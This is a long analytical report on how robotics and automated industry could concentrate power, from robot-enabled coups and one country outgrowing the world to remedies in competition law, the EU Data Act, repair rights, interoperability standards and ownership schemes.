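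Software can't occupy a building or arrest anyone, so a group trying to seize a state without the support of soldiers and police would need robots that could. Warehouse robots and delivery vans would be of little use, so owning a large civilian fleet wouldn't by itself allow anyone to stage a coup. The main danger would come from armed forces that had already replaced many of their people with robots.

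Such a force might not have to be large. 80,000 Hours points out that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading other forces not to intervene. But such a coup still depends on the people in those other forces, who could decide to resist. Today's armies use many drones, but people still command, supply and repair them. Mature democracies have almost never had coups, which is a good reason to think the risk is low now, but a weaker reason to think it would stay low if a coup needed fewer people.

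An automated factory might let a group build up its own armed force without workers who would notice and object. 80,000 Hours considers a secret military build-up possible if one group gains a huge lead in AI, but describes this as even more science-fictional than a coup using existing military systems. The group would also have to obtain materials and hide the factory's output, which would be hard if the country's government was still watching.

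Automated factories, ports and power stations could also help a group stay in power after a coup. The strike that defeated Kapp's 1920 coup in Germany would have achieved much less if machines had kept Berlin's water and electricity running. The new rulers would still need spare parts, and if their country imported its motors or chips, foreign governments could put pressure on them by refusing to sell.

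## Could one country's robot industry outgrow the rest of the world?

If robots could build more robots, along with the factories and power stations they need, a country whose robots multiplied faster than everyone else's could eventually produce more than all other countries combined. It could then dominate them without attacking anyone. Rough estimates suggest that such robots might double in number every year or so at first. No country has robots that can do this yet, and copying, trade and embargoes could all stop a leading country from outgrowing the rest.

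### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) use the title phrase to mean very fast growth in physical production once robots can build robots and the factories that make them. They expect it to follow an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. A company can copy a finished AI model millions of times at once, but would need years to build millions of robots.

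In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs them. A packer might wear a camera and a microphone while software monitors the work and gives advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They suggest that workers could become twice as productive, that better organisation could triple firms' output, and that twice as many people might do manual work once AI had taken over office jobs. These multiply to 12, which they round to 10.

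The evidence for the first two factors comes from existing differences among workers and firms. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. But top firms probably also hire better workers, so multiplying the two factors may count some of the same gain twice.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A group of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until together they could replace everything in the group, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Human labor would then no longer limit how fast production could grow. The third stage is nanotechnology, or machines on the scale of atoms, which could multiply faster because small things take less time to build.

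### How fast could robots build robots?

The doubling time is how long a growing stock takes to become twice as large. If the number of industrial robots in the world, 5 million, grows by 9% a year, it doubles in about eight years, since 1.09^8 is about 1.99.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Robots after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 8 years | 12 million |
| 41% | 2 years | 160 million |
| 100% | 1 year | 5.1 billion |

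For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate an initial doubling time of about a year, assuming today's machines and plenty of cheap AI to direct them. They reach this figure in two ways.

One method is to estimate how quickly existing factories could pay for new ones. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The paper prints both figures in billions, which doesn't affect the ratio.) If all that value went into new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four, but fast construction costs more, so the paper's final estimate is a year or less.

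This calculation leaves out mines and power stations, because value added excludes the materials and electricity that factories buy. Mines and power stations would have to double too, and they typically need more equipment per dollar of output than factories do, so the doubling time would be longer.

The other way is to ask how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as well as the average labourer, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the factory makes robots for many years. Doubling the number of robots would eventually require new factories, which normally take one to two years each to build. After adjusting for the factories and for cheaper AI labour,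 Davidson and Hadshar again estimate that doubling would take about a year or less.

They put less weight on this second estimate, which has a serious weakness. If a billion extra robots had to share today's tools, vehicles and buildings, each would add far less than $240,000 a year.

The paper's main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years", so the estimate is loose. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years while demand was high. But those industries could draw workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which would be harder if the whole economy had to double at once.

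Growth could also speed up, because goods usually become cheaper to make with practice. Across the whole economy, costs halve after production has doubled about three times. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy figure for robots and suggest a range of one to five doublings. Suppose it takes three, the number of robots initially doubles every year, and halving the cost also halves the doubling time. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. The number of robots would then grow 512-fold in just over five years, instead of the nine it would take if the doubling time stayed at one year.

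The paper bases its estimate of the maximum growth rate on animals, since fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks. This is the weakest part of the paper, because a rat finds its food ready-made and can't build a power station. The paper also extends the cost trends until robots use 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The resulting doubling time is a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the trend used, and so wide a range is of little use as a forecast.

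### How could a lead compound?

A country with fewer robots can overtake one with a large head start if its robot stock keeps growing faster. If country A has 1 million robots and doubles them every year, while country B has 10 million and doubles them every 18 months, A catches up in about 10 years.

| Year | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 5 | 32 million | 101 million |
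| 10 | 1.02 billion | 1.02 billion |
| 15 | 33 billion | 10 billion |

A catches up with B after about ten years. If both had doubled every year, B would have stayed ten times larger. To outgrow the world, a country therefore needs some reason to keep growing faster than the others.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which describes itself as speculative, suggests that size could be the reason. Today a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. If robots did the work, it could, and the new workers would produce still more output and better technology. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew. The essay illustrates this with a simple formula:

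Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is the number of years, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate is k times current output, so a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate. If k is 0.05, a country that starts with 2 units of output grows at 10% a year at first, and one that starts with 1 unit grows at 5%.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
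|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.3 | 75% |
| 9 | 20 | 1.8 | 92% |
| 9.9 | 200 | 2.0 | 99% |

The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year ten, so actual growth would have to slow before then. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much, even if it can do all the work people do.

A leading country needs a larger share of world output to outgrow the others if they trade with one another. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output. If all other countries traded with one another, they would form a bloc three times as large, which in this model would outgrow the United States. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or with its allies.

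Forethought thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution. The US share is already 25%, so it can't rise that much, but if American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of the total. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. China could also pass half if it led in AI, particularly if the most advanced AI required a huge industrial build-up.

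No country can make everything it needs, and a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output could accept that loss and still be ahead of the rest, or it could withdraw from trade gradually. Forethought is less sure that a leading country could stop others from copying its technology. The essay concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. The most likely case, according to the essay, is a US-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

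Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* forecasts more confidently that growth could reach tens of percent a year and that the leaders' economies would far surpass their rivals' within a decade. An economy growing at 30% a year expands nearly 14-fold in ten years, while one growing at 3% expands by only about a third.

A single company would have a harder time than a country outgrowing the rest of the world. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as machines and buildings. In a scenario from a Forethought essay, a company acquires $1 trillion of this capital and then has nine months before rivals match its AI. In that time, its capital would grow to $512 trillion if it doubled every month, but only to $1.7 trillion if it doubled every year. The essay describes this outcome as unlikely, though a later note calls it more plausible than the author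 first thought. The company would also need its government not to intervene while it built up this much industrial power.

### What are China and the United States doing?

Both governments treat robots as a source of national power. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, puts robotics at the centre of the country's industrial system, according to the International Federation of Robotics statement *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The plan aims to shift AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main driver of growth.

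China already installs about nine times as many factory robots as the United States each year, but it also has far more factory workers. According to The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026), China has 166 robots for every 10,000 factory workers, compared with 307 in the United States. China therefore has plenty of factory work left to automate.

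In January 2026, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialised grew faster than the rest, and referred to "American AI dominance". But in June the trade group A3 was still asking for a national robotics strategy, including a federal robotics office, tax incentives and a requirement that the government buy American robots.

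American policy has been more active on imports. Almost any product that emits radio waves needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). On 28 July 2026 the commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made "advanced robotic devices". According to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* (2026), these are mobile machines, including humanoids, four-legged robots and autonomous mobile robots. The fixed arms in most factories don't seem to be covered. In its public notice (2026), the FCC cites dependence on foreign suppliers and the danger that someone could "remotely commandeer" the robots or use them to spy on Americans.

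The ban has several exceptions. Companies may still import, sell and use models the commission had already approved, according to DLA Piper's *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List* (2026). The Department of War can exempt a new model, but the maker must commit to a plan for moving production to the United States, according to *Covered List Roundup*, a note by the law firm Wiley. In October the commission granted its first waiver for changes to an already approved robot. Intel received it for foreign-made factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

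The US ban on foreign-made humanoid robots will probably do more to protect American robot makers than to hold back Chinese ones. *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026) quotes a Morningstar analyst who expects no material slowdown in China's humanoid development, because China has a large manufacturing base and other export markets. *China fumes as US moves to restrict foreign-made robots, power inverters* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry said it would "resolutely retaliate" if the ban went ahead.

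The ban also covers robots made in allied countries such as Japan and Germany, so it does little to create the US-led bloc that Forethought has in mind.

The United States may impose tariffs on imported robots. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), a presidential proclamation of 28 October, ordered talks with trading partners. According to Stan (2026), in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*, the proclamation found that imports threaten national security, and tariffs are possible after 180 days. Tariffs would encourage companies to build robots in the United States, but at first they would make robots more expensive for American factories.

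The United States also depends on imports for the machines that make robot parts. In 2025 it imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it used, according to *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (Sun, 2026). American production would have to grow by 63% to 83% to replace these imports, even if demand stayed the same. Sun found no confirmed American volume producer of certain precision machines, including those that grind small gears. A country that wanted to double its robot factories every year would need many more machine tools.

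The United States now restricts exports of some materials, as China does with rare earths and magnets. In 2026 it began requiring licences to export tungsten scrap and "black mass" (shredded lithium-ion batteries), according to Thompson Hine (2026). Tungsten is used in cutting tools and black mass in new batteries, so recycling them at home would slightly reduce American dependence on foreign mines.

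### Limits that slow every country

Energy would probably become a problem early. If a humanoid robot draws 500 watts, the 5 billion robots in the yearly doubling example would draw 2.5 trillion watts, about 70% of the electricity the world now generates, and the factories and mines would need power too. If electricity supply could double only every two years, the number of robots couldn't double every year for long. The FCC's July decision also covers foreign-made power inverters, which solar panels need to feed the grid, so the United States has restricted one of the parts it would use to expand its electricity supply.

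Land would limit growth only much later. Solar farms for those 5 billion robots would cover an area about the size of the United Kingdom. The world could spare that much land, although permits and local opposition could delay construction. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the Earth could eventually support 100 trillion robots, each as efficient as a human body, using 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. To power them, solar panels that turn a fifth of sunlight into electricity would have to cover a quarter of the Earth's surface, an area nearly as large as all its land.

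Minerals could slow the first few doublings. If each humanoid needs 3 kg of magnets, a billion of them would need 3 million tonnes, roughly ten times what the world makes in a year. Davidson and Hadshar guess that shortages won't stop growth, because people have always found substitutes or better ways to mine. They also cite the human body as evidence that a capable machine can consist mostly of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. This is a good argument against a permanent limit, but past substitutions often took decades, and an economy that doubles every year would need them within months.

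The time it takes to build factories also limits growth. Tesla completed its Shanghai car factory in less than a year, so a determined builder may be able to double its capacity every year. Doubling every few weeks would require very different methods, since ordinary concrete takes about four weeks to reach its full strength.

These limits slow both the leader and its rivals, but not equally. A country with its own magnets, sunny land and machine-tool makers can grow while others wait for supplies. If the leader eventually reached a physical ceiling, the others could catch up. Forethought points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so the leader might stay ahead by claiming resources in space first, which could make a temporary lead permanent.

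### What could protect the countries behind?

A country that has fallen behind can best protect itself by copying the leading country's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. The leading country can keep its robot designs secret, but if it sells robots abroad, it can't easily stop buyers from taking them apart to copy them.

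Copying helps a follower less when growth is faster. Suppose a follower always reaches each size two years after the leader. If the leader doubles every year, it stays four times as large as the follower. If it doubles every six months, it is 16 times as large, and if it doubles every month, about 17 million times. So a two-year delay can leave a follower as a serious competitor or make it economically irrelevant, depending on the speed of growth.

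Poor countries may not be able to copy even that fast. Output per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*. Malians could in principle have used the same machines as the British for most of that time, but access to a technology isn't enough without money, skills and working institutions.

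A LessWrong commenter, responding to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that copying would become harder once AI systems did the research. No human employees would know the secrets, so none could leak them, and human spies could not get hired to steal them. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow the rest if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it. The argument about copying is plausible for software and designs, but less so for robots that customers can buy.

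Trade would also put many of the new factories outside the leading country. In Forethought's example, American AI directs German workers in German factories to build robots. American AI companies would compete for such customers, and a ban on serving them would cost the companies revenue and might send the customers to Chinese competitors. Germany would have the robots built in its factories, but much of the profit could still go to the United States. If American companies used that profit to buy the factories, Germany's protection would depend partly on its power to regulate or seize them.

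A country that controls an essential input, as China does with rare-earth magnets, could also slow the leading country by refusing to export it. This would work best early on, because a leading country with abundant robots and AI could eventually build its own mines and refineries or design motors that don't need rare earths.

Members of a leading bloc may also hesitate to start such a race. A Forethought essay gives the example of 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, so people who foresee this might prefer to keep trading with everyone. Forethought finds this argument less convincing for a single country, whose government could stop part of the country from breaking away.

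Forethought leaves military responses aside, but they could matter as much as copying. A country that expected to become powerless might blockade the leader or attack its factories while it still could. Nuclear weapons can also protect a country with a small economy. Russia produces only a few percent of the world's output, yet even much richer countries avoid fighting it directly. That protection might not last if faster growth also brought new weapons. Situational Awareness predicts that advanced AI will make impenetrable missile defences possible, and a country that had them could threaten a nuclear power with much less fear of retaliation.

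## Can competition law and rules on access and data prevent concentration?

Competition authorities can block mergers, split companies up or require them to serve rivals. Other rules give customers access to data, repairs and standard connections, which makes it easier to leave a supplier. These tools work best on companies that sell robots or software to others. They do little about a company that grows by building robots for itself, as Amazon has. Competition law also isn't meant to limit the power of governments.

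### Merger control

Merger control can stop a company from buying a competitor, supplier or customer at any layer. American authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. If AgiBot, with 43.1% of humanoid shipments on Counterpoint's count, bought Leju, with 2.9%, the index would rise by 2 × 43.1 × 2.9 = 250 points to about 3,120. Both figures are well over the American limits, but the companies are Chinese, so the decision would fall mainly to Chinese officials.

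The index doesn't detect a merger between a supplier and its customer. In 2012 Amazon paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, which made mobile robots for the warehouses of retailers such as Staples and Gap. US authorities didn't challenge the purchase, and Amazon stopped selling the robots to other companies. Quiet Logistics, one of Kiva's customers, responded by developing its own robots, and that business became Locus Robotics. Other retailers could then buy similar robots again, but Amazon had a head start of several years.

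Blocking a merger doesn't guarantee that the smaller company survives. Amazon gave up its plan to buy iRobot, the maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners, in January 2024 after the European Commission objected. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, and its Chinese manufacturer agreed to take it over.

Companies can also obtain another company's staff and technology without a merger. In August 2024 Amazon hired the founders of Covariant, a developer of AI models for robots, along with about a quarter of its staff, and licensed its models. Covariant remained a separate company, and deals of this kind can escape merger review.

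### The case against Amazon

If a company already dominates a market, the authorities can sue it for abusing that position. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023. The case is about Amazon's online shop, but one claim also bears on warehouse automation. Sellers on Amazon practically need its "Prime" badge, and the FTC alleges that Amazon made the badge conditional on using Amazon's storage and delivery service. If so, Amazon used its shop to fill its warehouses, while rival warehouse companies lost orders that could have helped them pay for automation.

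The FTC alleges that Amazon penalises sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere, and that its pricing rules cost American consumers over $11 billion a year. Amazon says the rules are about customer trust (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*).

Judge John Chun let the federal claims proceed in 2024 but dismissed some of the states' claims, Fortune (2024) reported. The non-jury trial is due to start in Seattle on 29 March 2027. That date could slip, because Amazon and the FTC disagree about whether delays in a related Californian case should postpone the trial, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. In October 2026 Amazon asked Chun to dismiss part of the case, according to a campaign page, Action Network's *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*. The last written replies before the trial are due on 23 December.

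Even if Amazon loses, Chun will decide on remedies later. The FTC might also settle. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that he was open to a deal that protected consumers, and called the case the most expensive he had. According to Michigan Public (2025), an FTC lawyer told Chun in March 2025 that the agency was in a "dire resource situation".

The trial would start three and a half years after the lawsuit was filed. Since the filing, Amazon's fleet has grown from about 750,000 robots to well over a million.

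Amazon has also changed some of its practices. According to *Amazon Is Expanding Its Monopoly* (Knox and Milani, 2026), a memo from an anti-monopoly campaign group, sellers who use other warehouses can keep the Prime badge but lose it if they miss Amazon's delivery targets. Sellers who use Amazon's service face no comparable risk when Amazon delivers late. Amazon also holds back every seller's money until at least seven days after delivery. It confirms its own deliveries faster, so sellers who use its network get paid sooner. The payment rule looks the same for everyone, and a court order that only banned Amazon from tying Prime to its warehouses might not affect it.

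Knox and Milani conclude that only a change in Amazon's structure would work. An article in The Sling, a website on competition policy, proposes separating the warehouses from the shop completely and running them as a cooperative. *Is the FTC Trying to Break Up Amazon?*, an article on the technology-industry blog Disruptive Competition Project, argues that a break-up could raise prices and harm small businesses.

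### Separation and equal access

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that lawsuits are too slow and deal with only one abuse at a time. They would add rules that apply in advance, like those for railways and telephone networks. They divide AI into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, summarises the main tools:

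- **separation**, which stops one company from owning several layers
- **equal access**, which makes a company serve all customers on the same terms
- **interoperability**, which makes it easier to switch between companies' products
- **public options**, such as government-run cloud computing

The proposal doesn't deal with robots, but the same tools could apply to robot makers, developers of driving software and fleet operators.

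Separation, which bars a supplier from competing with its customers, removes the supplier's reason to harm them. A company that runs delivery vans and also sells routing software to other carriers can profit from giving them worse software if their parcels then move to its own vans. If it had to sell the vans, it would only lose the software fee on each of those parcels.

The US Congress tried to separate transport from production in 1906, when it banned railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, such as coal from their own mines. In 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry coal from a company in which it owned shares, which left an easy way around the ban. Separation can also be costly. A software developer that isn't allowed to operate robots has to buy or negotiate for the data it needs to improve them, and some of the gain from coordinating the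 two businesses may be lost.

An equal-access rule doesn't require breaking up the company, but a regulator has to notice subtle discrimination, such as slower repairs or late updates for competitors. Equal prices may not be enough to protect competitors. If a software supplier charges every carrier 50 cents a parcel, including its own delivery business, its own fee stays within the company, while competitors' fees leave theirs. An equal-access rule may therefore need to be combined with some control over prices or with separation of the software and delivery businesses.

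Existing US law rarely forces a company to serve its rivals. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, describes three conditions a court applied in a case against Facebook. The company must have dealt with the rival before, it must still sell the product to similar customers, and it must have given up short-term profit to harm competition. Amazon's decision to stop selling Kiva's robots was probably lawful under this test, since it stopped selling to all outsiders and could say it needed the robots itself. Slawson proposes laws requiring suppliers of computing power for AI to treat customers neutrally. A similar law for robots could cover a supplier that had never served its rivals.

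### Would these rules raise prices or slow innovation?

Goldstein and Salib, who deny that AI is a natural monopoly, object most strongly to utility-style regulation, in which a government lets one company dominate and controls its prices and quality. Officials would have to judge which improvements were worth pursuing, when even leading researchers disagree about how AI will develop. Goldstein and Salib think the only way to find out which are worthwhile is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. If regulation reduced the reward for a successful bet, fewer companies would invest, and customers could get worse and more expensive products.

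Strict price control had clearly not kept American rail freight rates low. After Congress relaxed it in 1980, average rates, adjusted for inflation, fell by more than 40% over the next few decades, though part of the fall came from changes in what the railways carried and how far.

The objection is much weaker against rules that help competitors enter. Goldstein and Salib accept that such measures fit their analysis, though they doubt that a public AI developer could add much to an industry that already has plenty of private investment. They also leave out vertical integration, the main reason to want separation.

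Narechania and Sitaraman expect access rules to increase innovation, because more companies could build on the same infrastructure. The best evidence comes from 1956, when the Bell telephone company settled a US antitrust case by licensing its existing patents for free. A 2020 study by Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer found that the free licenses led to a lasting increase in innovation in other industries. They found no effect in telecommunications, where Bell could still shut competitors out.

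The Bell case suggests that access to technology helps only where newcomers can also reach customers. Bell gave up patents it already had, so the case doesn't show what would happen if a company knew in advance that it would have to share future inventions. For robots, the argument for rules on access and switching is therefore stronger than the argument for detailed price controls.

### What the EU Data Act gives to users of machines

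The EU's Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. It covers connected products, which include tractors, delivery vans and warehouse robots. The "user" is anyone who owns or rents the machine, and has three main rights:

- The user can get the data the machine records, free of charge, in the same quality as the manufacturer has and, where feasible, in real time.
- The user can tell the manufacturer to send these data to another company, such as an independent workshop. The manufacturer may charge that company a reasonable fee.
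- The manufacturer may use the machine's non-personal data only if a contract with the user allows it.

Manufacturers must also design machines that go on sale after 12 September 2026 so that users can easily get the data. The smallest manufacturers are exempt.

A warehouse could therefore obtain its robots' positions, battery levels and fault codes. It has no right to the software or to information the manufacturer derived from the data using its own complex methods, so a model trained on ten years of the warehouse's traffic would normally stay with the manufacturer. The manufacturer can also write permission to use the data into its standard contract, and a customer with few alternatives will probably sign.

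The Act bans both the user and the company that receives the data from using it to develop a competing machine. A workshop can use fault codes to repair a robot, but a rival manufacturer could hardly use the same records to train the AI in its own robot. The Act therefore weakens a manufacturer's hold over repairs and other services much more than it does the data feedback loop. Companies the EU has designated as digital "gatekeepers", including Amazon, can't receive data through this right.

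Trade secrets are the most disputed limit. A manufacturer can demand confidentiality measures before it hands over data, and in exceptional cases it can refuse if it would probably suffer serious economic damage even with those measures. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed also allowing refusal when there is a high risk that secrets would leak to countries with weaker legal protection. Under this change, if a German warehouse wanted to switch to Chinese robots, its old supplier might refuse to send the new one sensitive data.

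*Regulating Data* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) identifies trade secrets and switching between cloud services as the main points of dispute over the Data Act. Amendments drafted in the European Parliament (2026) would keep refusal to share data as a last resort, for cases where technical and contractual safeguards are not enough. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the original rules remained in force. The EU had already amended its AI Act through a separate law.

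Rules on switching cloud providers matter to a warehouse if its fleet software runs on the supplier's computers. From 12 January 2027, the Data Act bans cloud providers from charging customers for moving their data and other digital assets elsewhere. The Commission's proposal would relax the rules for some custom-made services under older contracts, and those services could include software adapted to a particular warehouse.

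### The right to repair

Data can show why a machine has failed, but an independent workshop also needs parts, manuals and sometimes passwords. Farmers have won the clearest repair rights. Since January 2024, a Colorado law has required makers of farm equipment to supply owners and independent workshops with parts, software, tools and manuals on fair terms. Manufacturers don't have to reveal trade secrets, and owners can't use the law to switch off safety or emissions controls. EU law requires tractor makers to give independent workshops the same repair information as their own dealers.

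John Deere promised American farmers access to manuals and diagnostic tools in a voluntary 2023 agreement. In January 2025 the FTC and two states sued the company anyway, alleging that only its dealers could get a fully working version of its repair software. A right to repair can thus fail if owners get software that can read error codes but can't pair a new part with the machine.

Repair laws give much weaker protection to owners of warehouse and factory robots. Most American repair laws cover consumer goods, wheelchairs or farm machines. The EU's 2024 repair directive covers listed consumer products such as washing machines and phones.

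US copyright law also generally bans breaking digital locks. Since 2015 an exemption has let owners of cars and tractors do so for repairs. In 2024 officials considered a similar exemption for industrial equipment, but granted it only for food machines in shops and restaurants, such as ice-cream makers. Even where an exemption applies, manufacturers don't have to help, and nobody may sell tools designed mainly to break the locks.

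Safety is a good reason for some restrictions. A badly repaired robot can injure the person working next to it, and a robot whose speed limit has been altered may be unable to stop in time. From January 2027, anyone who substantially modifies a machine in the EU can take on the manufacturer's legal duties for it. The risk of injury is a reason to test repairs and hold the repairer responsible, but it doesn't justify locking out a competent workshop.

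### One control system for several makers' robots

VDA 5050 is a standard from the German car and machinery industries that lets one control system direct mobile robots from several makers. The control system sends each robot an order listing the points to pass and what to do at each. It releases only the first part of the route, and the robot must wait at the end of it until the system releases more. If two robots from different makers approach the same crossing, the system can release the crossing to one and hold the other. The robots report their position, load, battery level and faults in a common format.

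With such a standard, a warehouse operator that has 200 robots from one maker can ask several makers to bid for the next 50. Otherwise, the operator may have to buy from the same maker again or run two control systems that can't track each other's robots.

The standard does not govern each robot's internal software. The maker still controls how the robot navigates and avoids people, and still supplies updates and many of the parts. A maker that can disable its robots remotely keeps that power. Makers can also add special actions, such as a particular way of lifting a container, that another company's control system may not support.

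The supplier of the control system may become harder to replace than any robot maker, because it holds the warehouse's traffic rules and the connections to the warehouse's stock records, and collects data from every robot. If most warehouses chose the same control system, the VDA 5050 standard would have increased competition among robot makers while concentrating the market for control systems. The standard also doesn't cover vans on public roads, robot arms that pick goods, or systems in which the robots and shelves form a single machine.

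### Bargaining over data together

A single customer has little power over how a supplier uses the customer's data. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that people and organisations that produce information bargain as a group. The proposal mainly concerns information from journalists, researchers and artists, but it also covers records of how people use AI products.

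The argument is that because information is cheap to copy, competition drives its price towards zero when many sellers hold similar information. Whoever can collect and process the most information then gets most of its value, and everyone else has less reason to produce any. AI strengthens this effect because it can extract value from information that used to need experts to interpret it.

Under the proposal, producers would hand their rights to a trusted intermediary, which would negotiate payment, reporting and limits on how AI developers may use the data. Competing companies that jointly refuse to sell might break competition law, so Vincent and colleagues ask governments to create explicit exemptions. They also want better methods for estimating how much each dataset improves a model.

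Numbers matter in such a negotiation. Suppose a supplier trains on equal amounts of data from 50 customers, and each tenfold increase in data raises a robot's success rate by about 16 percentage points, as in *Open-HumanWAM*.

| Customers who withdraw their data | Data left | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.1 points |
| 25 | 50% | 4.8 points |
| 45 | 10% | 16 points |

A supplier can ignore one customer that threatens to withdraw its data, but not 45 that do so together. The Data Act would strengthen such a group in Europe, since a manufacturer needs each user's agreement to use non-personal data. The threat works mainly on future models, because withdrawing data doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. The supplier could also pay people to record new data.

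Vincent and colleagues consider ordinary regulation insufficient, partly because AI companies have so much political influence. But the exemption they ask for would also need political support, and a badly designed one could let large retailers form a cartel. Collective bargaining also gives no leverage over Amazon's warehouses, where one company both produces the data and trains the models. The workers there could ask for a say over the data, but they would produce less of it as automation advances.

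### A warehouse that wants to change supplier

Suppose a German warehouse owns 200 mobile robots that cost €6 million and have half their working life left. Its supplier raises the yearly fee for software and maintenance, and a competing supplier offers a better deal. The second column shows the cost of leaving if the old robots work only with the old supplier's software, and the third shows the cost if the warehouse can use VDA 5050, the Data Act and a repair right like Colorado's.

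| Cost of leaving | Without the rules | With the rules | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapping robots that still work | €3 million | €0 | Repair rights and VDA 5050 |
| New control software | €2 million | €0 | VDA 5050 |
| New maps and traffic records | €1 million | €0.5 million | Data Act |
| Business lost during the change | €4 million | €0.5 million | VDA 5050 |
| Total | €10 million | €1 million | |

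If the warehouse plans five years ahead, its current supplier can charge up to €2 million a year more than the competitor before the warehouse would save money by switching. With the rules, it can charge only €0.2 million a year more.

VDA 5050 accounts for most of the saving, but only if the old robots support it and the control system comes from a company other than the old supplier. The warehouse could then add the competitor's robots a few at a time. The Data Act would let the warehouse send its traffic records to the competitor, but not the old supplier's trained models. The repair right is hypothetical, since no German law gives it to owners of warehouse robots. Without it, the old supplier could refuse to sell parts and force the warehouse to scrap working machines.

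Competition law would also help. Merger control could stop the old supplier from buying the competitor. An equal-access duty would make the old supplier keep selling updates at the price other customers pay while the warehouse changed suppliers. Separation would matter only if the supplier also ran warehouses. A lawsuit would be a poor substitute for any of these because it would take too long. The Amazon case has needed three and a half years to reach trial, and in that time the warehouse would overpay by €7 million, at €2 million a year. Joint bargaining would be most useful before the warehouse bought the robots, when it and other customers could insist on VDA 5050 and a supply of parts.

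If the warehouse had instead bought a system whose robots, shelves and software work only together, VDA 5050 would not help. Leaving it would still cost about €9.5 million, even with full access to the data.

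## Would spreading ownership or income also spread power?

A share of the income from robots would make people richer and less dependent on a job, but it would give them little say in how anyone uses the machines. Company shares can carry votes. In most proposals, though, a fund manager or a government would cast those votes for everyone, so a fund large enough to restrain private owners would hold a great deal of power. Norway and Alaska have kept public funds going for decades, but their governments have changed what the funds do for citizens.

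### Income without a vote

In autumn 2025 Tesla's board proposed a pay award for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion. The award could raise his stake from 13% to about a quarter if Tesla met targets that included delivering a million humanoid robots. Musk told investors that his main concern was voting control. According to The Autopian's *Tesla's quarterly earnings call ends with discussion about what's most important*, he asked whether he could "just be ousted at some point in the future" after building a "robot army".

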